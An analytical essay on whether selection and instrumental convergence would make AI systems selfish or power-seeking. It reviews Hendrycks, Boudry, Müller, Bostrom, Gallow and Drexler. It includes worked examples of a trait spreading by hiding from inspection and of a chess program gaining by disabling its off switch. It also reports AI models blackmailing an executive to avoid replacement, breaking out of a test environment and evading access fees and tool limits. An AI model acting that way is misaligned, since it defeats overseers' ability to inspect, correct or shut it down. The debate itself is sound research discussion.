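In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From these premises he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

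To support the premise about AI development, Hendrycks uses three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs in any population that meets all of them:

1. Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
2. Retention: later members resemble the earlier ones from which they derive.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies or successors than others.

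The conditions don't require ordinary reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually based its newer browser, Edge, on the same technology, so Chrome's design spread into a rival product.

AI systems appear to meet all three conditions. They vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different tasks. Developers reuse code, training data and designs, so even a system trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Some systems attract more users and imitators than others. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks himself says that car designs, musical genres and legal systems meet them too.

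He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene that made them kind to all cubs would soon become rare.

Hendrycks expects something similar with AI. If a company uses one system that it can easily switch off and another that it can't switch off without stopping the business, it is more likely to keep the second. If some firms tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs only not to get caught, the agents with the looser rule have more options. They will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy them. Training can have a similar effect. If human testers reward the answers they believe to be true,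 a system can score well by telling them what they already think.

Competition also pushes people to supervise less, because a firm that checks every decision its AI systems make will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who expect certain defeat unless they give their weapons more autonomy, which they believe carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They might accept that risk even if losing control could kill everyone. He thinks developers have already traded some control for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they can't fully explain how a modern system trained on data reaches its answers.

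Animals also evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would evolve to help people. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, and humans may become as unnecessary to AI systems as horses became to farmers with tractors. Kin selection favors helping relatives, but AI systems would be much more similar to each other than to humans. Competition between groups favors those whose members work well together, and a group of machines might do better without slower human members. A very intelligent machine might discover that harming people is wrong, but this would protect people only if moral truths exist, they are good for humans, and the machine acts on them.

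Hendrycks's broad use of the word "selfish" weakens the argument. He applies it to a system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if the system has no concept of a human being. By that standard, spreadsheet software that replaced bookkeepers was selfish too. It is easy to show that competition spreads this kind of selfishness, but people can still change or abandon a spreadsheet. Humans would lose control only to systems they could no longer correct or remove, and the argument needs separate evidence that selection would produce those.

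Hendrycks doesn't consider this outcome inevitable and proposes several remedies. Developers could train systems to weigh different moral views by simulating a parliament in which each view has delegates who bargain and vote. They could also add an artificial conscience (a separate component that blocks harmful actions) and build tools to inspect what a system has learned. Governments could regulate AI, and a coalition of AI systems could restrain any system that tried to seize power.

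He expects each remedy to fail sometimes. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI system might likewise behave well only under inspection. The coalition could turn against people or be too weak to restrain its strongest member. He therefore recommends using many imperfect safeguards together and reducing the competition that drives selection.

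### How fast a variant spreads

Suppose that 1% of the copies of an AI system have a trait that makes them produce 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>/99. More than half of all copies have the trait after 49 generations, and more than 99% have it after 97.

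How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If developers produce a new model every three months, 97 generations take about 24 years, which gives them plenty of time to notice. If a program copies itself once an hour, 97 generations take about four days. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

A breeder who dislikes the trait could remove every copy in which they notice it. If they notice it every time, the trait disappears in one generation. If they notice it in only a fraction *d* of the copies that have it, copies with the trait leave 1.1 × (1 − *d*) times as many successors as copies without it. The trait then spreads if *d* is below about 9% and declines if *d* is higher.

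| Share of copies with the trait that the breeder removes each generation | Successors compared with ordinary copies | Share of all copies after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.88 | about 1 in 35 million |

The breeder can miss some copies with the trait and still eliminate it, as long as all of them are equally easy to notice. But suppose one copy in 10,000 has a version of the trait that the breeder notices only 2% of the time. If the breeder removes 20% of the copies with the obvious version, that version dies out, while copies with the hidden version leave 7.8% more successors per generation than ordinary copies. The hidden version makes up about 15% of all copies after 100 generations and 99.7% after 200.

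Hiding would have brought no advantage without a breeder. If a breeder removes 20% of the obvious copies, hidden copies are 22.5% more likely than obvious ones to survive each generation. If the breeder removes 90%, hidden copies are nearly ten times as likely to survive.

The hidden version still fails to spread if hiding reduces its copies by more than about 7%, or if the breeder learns to notice more than 9% of its copies. It also has to arise, which is less likely in a small population. The calculation therefore shows that selection can defeat an inattentive breeder, but not how often this would happen.

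### Domesticated and feral evolution

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In clear cases, which include most animals, offspring inherit their traits faithfully from one or two parents, variation is plentiful, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Marginal cases lack some of these properties. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but don't vary, and an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without producing offspring.

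AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes. The most important difference, and the main basis of Boudry and Friederich's case, is that people with some understanding of the technology choose which systems to build and keep. The tangled lines of descent are less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest, because bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread faster.

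Some critics of this argument compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Selection can therefore produce the opposite of selfishness if the breeder wants it to.

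Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that people choose AI systems under competitive pressure, not as they would ideally like to, so nearly all industrial AI development "is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich accept this wide use of the term, but they object that he changes its meaning partway through. He relies on the wide meaning, which includes deliberate breeding, to say that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his reasons for expecting selfishness come from wild animals, which nobody breeds.

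This is a strong criticism of the argument's logic, but it doesn't settle which traits commercial breeders will select. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Their evidence that competition can favour safety comes from other dangerous technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

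In both industries, accidents are hard to hide. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its possible failures harder to list, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They answer that people bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Those breeders sometimes got bad results they didn't expect, such as poisonous potatoes, but a potato doesn't behave differently when it is inspected, as an AI system might.

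An AI system that understood how its developers choose between systems might hide the dispositions they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular, because only a system that was already selfish would have a reason to hide. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. The hidden version in the calculation could spread this way without intending anything, but it would have to go unnoticed for a great many generations. Whether training could give systems such motives in some other way is a separate question.

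Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect AI systems to evolve a drive to preserve themselves and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off if the systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly argues that computers cannot take over from humans unless they learn to replicate themselves without any human help and keep improving at it. But software can copy itself onto existing computers, so a feral population of AI systems could appear long before machines can build new computers, though it would still depend on hardware and electricity that people supply.

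Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Even if the systems did this, people would still have lost control over which ones existed.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current research. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral evolution.

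Szathmáry fears a new "major transition", a term biologists use for rare changes in how life is organised, such as the origin of multicellular organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier ones in nearly four billion years. He warns of a transition in which evolving AI would replace or at least dominate humans, though other writers imagine humans and AI merging into one evolutionary unit.

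Small digital ecosystems have existed for decades. In one called Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside an isolated computer. Nobody sets them a goal, yet parasites have evolved that exploit the other programs, followed by parasites of those parasites. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed for PNAS, Boudry accepts Tierra as a case of blind evolution. Müller and colleagues regard another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a step towards an ecosystem. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result on software bugs and coding problems. Boudry disagrees with them and classes the process as breeding, because people chose the tests.

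The most serious objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Breeders have mostly selected animals for docility, which strengthens human control, or for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't affect it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that selecting for cognitive ability closes "the very gap that enables human control".

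In reply, Boudry points out that developers have improved chess programs for decades, until no grandmaster can beat them, and the programs are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce a drive to escape. But chess programs can't write software, find security flaws or persuade anyone, the abilities that would help a system evade control. Developers now select AI systems for several of these abilities because customers will pay for them.

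Border collies may be a closer comparison. Shepherds bred them to learn quickly and kept full control of their breeding, but even the cleverest collie can't work out why its owner keeps some puppies and not others. Breeders have never had to control animals that could work this out. Selecting for one trait can also bring unwanted ones, as when breeders selected chickens for rapid growth and got birds with weak legs. Control over AI could therefore weaken without anyone selecting for disobedience.

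Imperfect control can also make a population harder to control. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and the hidden version in the calculation spreads for the same reason. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the April paper, recommends that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, "absolute and complete". This would be very difficult to achieve, because anyone can already copy and modify open-weight models, whose developers have published the numbers that training produced.

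Müller and colleagues think that when so many different people copy AI systems, the process looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way, with thousands of farmers each choosing their own seed or animals. He adds that AI systems are less likely to all evolve towards the same selfish type when their breeders have different aims. If some users select systems for holding people's attention or getting past filters, he considers that harmful breeding by people, not blind evolution.

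The difference matters less for human control than he suggests. A spammer who keeps whichever version gets past the filters is selecting for evasion, whatever they intend. Darwin called the middle ground "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring some animals without planning to change it. A population of AI systems could become hard to control in this way even if people had made every choice.

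Boudry himself finds it plausible that feral AI will appear one day, by accident or malice, and that people won't be able to eradicate it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of his essay, illustrates the difficulty with smallpox, the only human disease that people have eradicated. But he points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which domesticated AI systems hunt the feral ones and neither side wins permanently.

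Parasites and predators do sometimes wipe out the species they live on. A fungus that people carried around the world has probably wiped out dozens of amphibian species. Boudry also counts humans as an exception among predators, because they helped drive many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face much more capable opponents than those animals. Domesticated AI systems can defend people against feral ones only if they stay obedient and keep up with the feral systems. Even a lasting stalemate would leave people sharing their computers with programs they couldn't remove.

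In a commentary published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the warning about how close it was "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) answered that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that such caution can also do harm. For example, several European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about the size of the danger.

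Müller and colleagues also argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures over a billion uses. Boudry replies that animal breeders have always judged by outward traits. But one bad-tempered dog can do only limited harm, so breeders could make mistakes and learn from them.

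Müller and colleagues warn that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including replication. Boudry argues instead that current systems only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. Deceptive wing markings help a moth leave more offspring, but a deployed chatbot gains no descendants by misleading a user. This is usually true of a single conversation, but not of training as a whole. If users rate flattering answers highly and developers train the next version on those ratings, misleading answers affect how that version behaves.

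Researchers have found in laboratory tests that some current AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues regard this ability as a possible starting point for evolution, not a product of it. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay, which said that AI systems have always been under "total domestication", pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident doesn't refute Boudry, because he uses "domestication" in a technical sense that concerns reproduction. But it shows that people can control which systems exist and still lose control of what those systems do. Feral evolution would also require copies that survived and passed on useful differences over many generations.

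### Facts that would decide the dispute

Regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone can measure it, as Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out in July. They propose checking an AI agent, together with the software around it, for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other features persist from one version to the next.
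- It can vary, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Something determines which versions survive, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers, web browsers or robots.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry. No agent could acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign every variant, be able to revoke it, and show in advance that they could shut it down under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these requirements are yes-or-no rules, not numerical limits, but an auditor could check them. The auditor's findings would also help settle who controls copying, how faithfully traits pass from one version to the next, and which traits spread.

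Companies still decide which of the largest systems to train and release. They could lose part of this control if AI does more of the design work, even if no system escapes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case where people control the fitness function, which determines which programs get computing resources, but the programs determine how likely each possible successor is. Someone who picks the best of ten designs has limited control if AI systems produced all ten. The clearest evidence of feral evolution would be a line of AI systems that kept reproducing and changing after people had tried to delete it, but Müller and colleagues don't claim that one exists.

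The calculation assumed that every copy inherits the trait. If more than about 9% of copies lost it in each generation, the trait would decline despite its 10% advantage. Retraining or a complete redesign could remove traits at that rate. But AI systems can pass on what they have learned, for instance through stored memories, while most animals pass on mainly their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this as one reason AI could evolve faster than living things. Records of ancestry would let researchers measure how often a trait survives from one version to the next.

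It is harder to find out which traits spread. Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that companies are selecting for good behaviour, but scores would also rise if systems were only getting better at passing the tests. Developers could partly tell the difference by holding back some tests and never using the results to choose or train a system. If behaviour improved just as much on those tests, that would be good evidence that domestication was working, but improvement only on the tests used for selection would mean that developers were selecting for the ability to pass them.

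## Whether capable machines would want to rule

Many critics doubt that a machine would want power at all. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal. By that definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors dominate one another and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are also intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

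Bostrom is on the other side of this argument, but he agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The two sides disagree about whether such a machine would still have a reason to seek power in order to count more sand.

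### A harmless goal and an off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special precautions. He chose chess because it sounds safe. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the written version of his conference talk, an earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) shortened the argument, saying that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off.

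Bostrom gave the idea its general form and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

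The thesis doesn't require a machine to fear death or enjoy power. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, pointing out that most people file tax returns without a drive to do so. He also limits the claim about survival to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. A program that can copy itself might have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

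Suppose a chess program's only goal is to win as many games as possible this year. It has 1,000 games to play and wins 60% of them on average. After the tenth game, there is a 50% chance that its engineers will switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it will win 303 games on average, the midpoint between 6 wins if it is switched off and 600 if it isn't. If it gives up five games to disable the switch, it will win 597 on average. The program therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though it places no value on its own survival.

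The attempt might fail. Suppose that engineers who catch the program will dismantle it at once, leaving it with no wins. It should still try if the chance of getting caught is below about 49%. But if the engineers had only a 1% chance of switching it off when it made no attempt, it could expect 594 wins by doing nothing, and it should try only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.5%.

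Changing a machine's goal can remove its reason to resist shutdown. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry recommends goals that apply only while a system is running and stay subject to further instructions. He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero. A program whose only goal is to find the best move in the current position loses nothing if someone unplugs it between moves, and he points out that no chess engine has ever resisted being unplugged.

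Such goals need careful wording, though. If the program aimed for the highest possible percentage of wins, it would have a perfect score after winning its first game, and then a reason to get itself switched off. A penalty for resistance also works only if someone detects the resistance. Conditional goals show that resistance isn't inevitable, but developers would still have to find a way to instil them.

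### Gallow's criticism

The main philosophical criticism of Bostrom's thesis is *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. It separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent if it had them, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because that would take too much time and he would probably fail. Only the second claim predicts what a machine will do. A machine that wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, because that would take longer.

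Some defenders of the thesis reply that acquiring resources would have only very small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how small the downsides would be for a machine without assuming something about its desires.

He then asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much the agent wants it, and draws every number independently from the same kind of symmetrical distribution. In any single choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to leave it alone.

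Three biases appear in more complicated choices. The first is towards options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option is worth the average of its possible outcomes, and averages are less often extreme than single values, so an uncertain option is less often the best one. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others could each lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. If the value the agent places on each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve, the agent chooses the certain option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

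An agent with random desires is also more likely to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize on each of ten days, knows in advance what they will be, and can take only one. Nine times in ten, its favourite will not be the first prize, so it will wait. But this is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which brings another choice if it survives. With random desires, it would be more likely to play.

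The third bias is towards keeping present desires. Suppose an agent can choose either *a* or *b* if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Two of the three possible results require it to keep its desires, so the result it likes best will be one of those two about two times in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He calls the thesis "mostly false" but with "grains of truth", and denies that it makes catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Even an agent that wanted power might stop well short of causing a catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival, for instance because it gives some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

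The bias towards keeping desires matters most for human control. As Gallow acknowledges, an agent that wants to keep its desires may not let people shut it down to change them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject even this bias. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, because rationality requires it to take the means only to goals it has, and it no longer has that one. This may be right about rationality, but it offers limited reassurance, because before the change the agent still has the old goal and can foresee that a new one would interfere with achieving it.

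Gallow's result also has limited application to real machines because it assumes random desires. Nobody would train a system to have independent preferences about every possible history of the world. A company is more likely to train it to increase sales or find security flaws, and money, computing power and continued operation help with both. Gallow undermines the claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to seek power, but not a similar claim about the goals developers have reasons to choose. He ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

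### What machines do not inherit

One reason to expect AI systems to have harmless goals is that they didn't evolve as animals did. Zador and LeCun argue that machines never needed a survival instinct because they never had to survive natural selection. The engineer Eric Drexler develops this argument in *The Resource Frame*, a 2025 essay revised in January 2026. An animal that fails to stay alive leaves no descendants, so evolution built every animal's abilities around survival and reproduction. Developers instead adjust a model's internal numbers to make it better at tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, and nothing in that process rewards the model for continuing to exist.

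Drexler thinks the usual result is "responsive agency", in which a system acts only when someone gives it a task. A single product may also combine dozens of models that run only briefly, so it is unclear what would try to preserve itself. He expects the main danger to come from systems that are too good at pleasing people, as social media feeds already are.

He calls the arguments for instrumental convergence correct "given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on long-term final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. He lists ways systems could meet that condition, including training through long interaction with an environment, imitation of human behaviour, and companies' pursuit of profit. He considers these risks easier to address than an inborn drive, because people can change the training or the design.

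Drexler argues that pessimists must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only one safe way to organise capable systems. He proposes that some models draft plans, people choose among them, other models carry out limited tasks, and a further set check the results. A safe design would show that the danger can be avoided, but people could still lose control if one developer built a persistent, independent agent. Companies have an obvious reason to want a system that can work for days without paid supervision.

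Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. The goals of evolved creatures are lasting drives that hold in every situation and belong to a self that wants to survive, whereas the goals people program into machines are narrow and depend on the context. An opponent can predict a chess engine's moves by assuming it wants to win, but its "wanting" ends with the game.

In August 2026, Francis Heylighen, who works on complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, published a more ambitious version of the argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the fact that living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison already distinguishes good from bad in this sense. But if the power fails in a data centre, a language model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes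 that such models have no goals except those that users give them.

Heylighen also argues that a single-minded machine could not work. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than any computer could examine, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and every living person, as well as how its countermeasures affected one another. People cope because they use their values to judge what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks language models cope because they have learned the same values from human writing. In his view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

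This is a good argument against a machine that tries to calculate everything. But chess programs beat every human player without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice one, such as an engineer about to switch it off. Heylighen also assumes that public texts rarely contain criminal plans, although histories, novels and news reports contain many. He accepts that a system trying to save its user's job might decide to blackmail the user's boss, which would be a harmful means to a harmless goal.

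### Agents that behave as if they had goals

Evolution could explain why humans want to dominate, but similar behaviour could have other sources. In a reply that Boudry quotes, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that the group assumes each system has a coherent set of drives. Even if he is right, some systems may behave as if they had such drives. If an agent works towards the same goal for a week and gets around every obstacle, its owners face much the same problem whether the goal came from evolution, a user's instruction or an imitation of a character in a novel.

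Training could encourage machines to resist human control. Developers who reward a system for finishing long tasks also reward it for overcoming obstacles, and some obstacles are restrictions that people imposed deliberately. A system can learn that an interruption usually means an unfinished task even if it has no wish to survive.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay gave a simple version of this reply. AI was recently just a chatbot, the reader wrote, but agents can now pursue goals for about an hour, and that length doubles roughly every seven months. These figures understate recent progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But METR measures how hard a task is for people. A system could finish a very long task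 and then accept an unrelated one without resistance.

Goal stability therefore needs its own tests. An agent with a stable goal would return to it after an interruption, pursue it even when the same situation is described differently, and keep pursuing it after its users had asked for something else. Current agents often fail to do this, and Boudry calls them a "hot mess". An incoherent agent can do serious damage, but it is unlikely to carry out a long plan to take power.

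A much-discussed simulation shows how hard it is to infer motives from behaviour. Testers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, oversee email at an imaginary company, where a new executive planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude found evidence of the executive's affair in his inbox and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story, because every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail. That is plausible, and the result is weak evidence of a lasting wish to survive. But an executive at a real company would have received the same threat, whatever Claude's motive. Boudry thinks this kind of role-play is reason enough not to give agents unrestricted access to email or bank accounts.

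### Values from training, and tests of the result

The more hopeful part of the objection is that people can give machines values that favour humans. Zador and LeCun mention the First Law of Robotics, a rule in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbids robots to harm people. Heylighen explains that a written rule wouldn't be enough, because people disagree about whether junk food or abortion counts as harm, and they never write down most of what they value. King Midas, for example, asked for gold without considering that he also needed to eat. Similarly, a machine that measured happiness by counting smiles might fill the world with tiny smiling faces.

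Language models learn values differently, from human writing and from people who rate their answers. Heylighen reports that as models become better at reasoning, they also seem to become better at moral reasoning. This is encouraging, because a machine that doesn't understand what people value can't reliably protect it. But a model can understand values without being committed to them, just as a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong can also write a blackmail email.

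Developers have to judge from tests which of these a model will do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts from misalignment that appears only in some. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, undetected form of the first kind. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests. Each source alone led Anthropic to rate such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them justifies more confidence if they would fail for different reasons, but less if a model could make several of them fail at once by recognising when it is being tested.

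Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations. It also says that models may be better at acting covertly than they appear, that their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find than expected. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have the severe kind of misalignment.

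Anthropic has become less confident in recent months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done during cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". In tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This shows poor judgement about whom to obey rather than ambition, and it fits Drexler's and Heylighen's worry about systems that are too eager to please.

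Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still "low". But he described Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "a function of vibes", because nobody has said in advance what result would change them.

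Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude getting around a token or fee requirement for access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. One would expect this behaviour from a system that treats restrictions as obstacles to its task, even if it has no wish for power.

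All these ratings come from a company judging its own products, and "low" has no agreed numerical meaning. The ratings give some reason to think that current models don't secretly want to rule, but they are weaker evidence about future systems that run for longer, know more about how people test them, and have more to gain by resisting.

### How people treat gorillas

Suppose developers succeed and machines more powerful than people care about human welfare. The best-documented case of a stronger species deciding to protect a close relative is the mountain gorilla. Around 1960 the zoologist George Schaller estimated that about 450 lived in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. By 1981 about 250 remained. Later counts found 380 in 2003, 480 in 2010 and 604 in 2016. A 2018 count found another 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, bringing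 the total to 1,063. That year the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the mountain gorilla from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

People caused both the decline and the recovery. Poachers killed gorillas, and around 1970 Rwanda turned about two fifths of its gorilla park into farms for pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticides. Protection later reversed the trend, but ordinary protection was not enough. In 2011 the primatologist Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups of Virunga gorillas over four decades. Groups used to people, and so monitored daily and treated by vets, grew by about 4% a year, while groups with only ranger patrols and similar measures shrank by about 0.7% a year.

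The gorillas had no say in any of this. Grauer's gorillas, close relatives in the eastern Congo, have similar abilities but lived through war and illegal mining. Their population fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000 by recent estimates.

A stronger party's kindness can therefore make a large difference, but it may come late and favour one group over another. People, unlike gorillas, can try to shape the stronger party's values in advance. If Gallow is right that agents tend to keep their desires, a machine's values would probably last whether they were good or bad, so people would need to find and correct any mistakes while the machines still let them.

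## Whether institutions would keep humans in charge

Humans have courts, title deeds and votes, which mountain gorillas lack, and these institutions regularly let weak people overrule strong ones. An elderly widow keeps a house that several of her neighbours could take from her by force. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings that incriminated him. The court commanded no soldiers and Nixon was commander-in-chief of the US armed forces, yet he gave up the tapes and announced his resignation about two weeks after the ruling.

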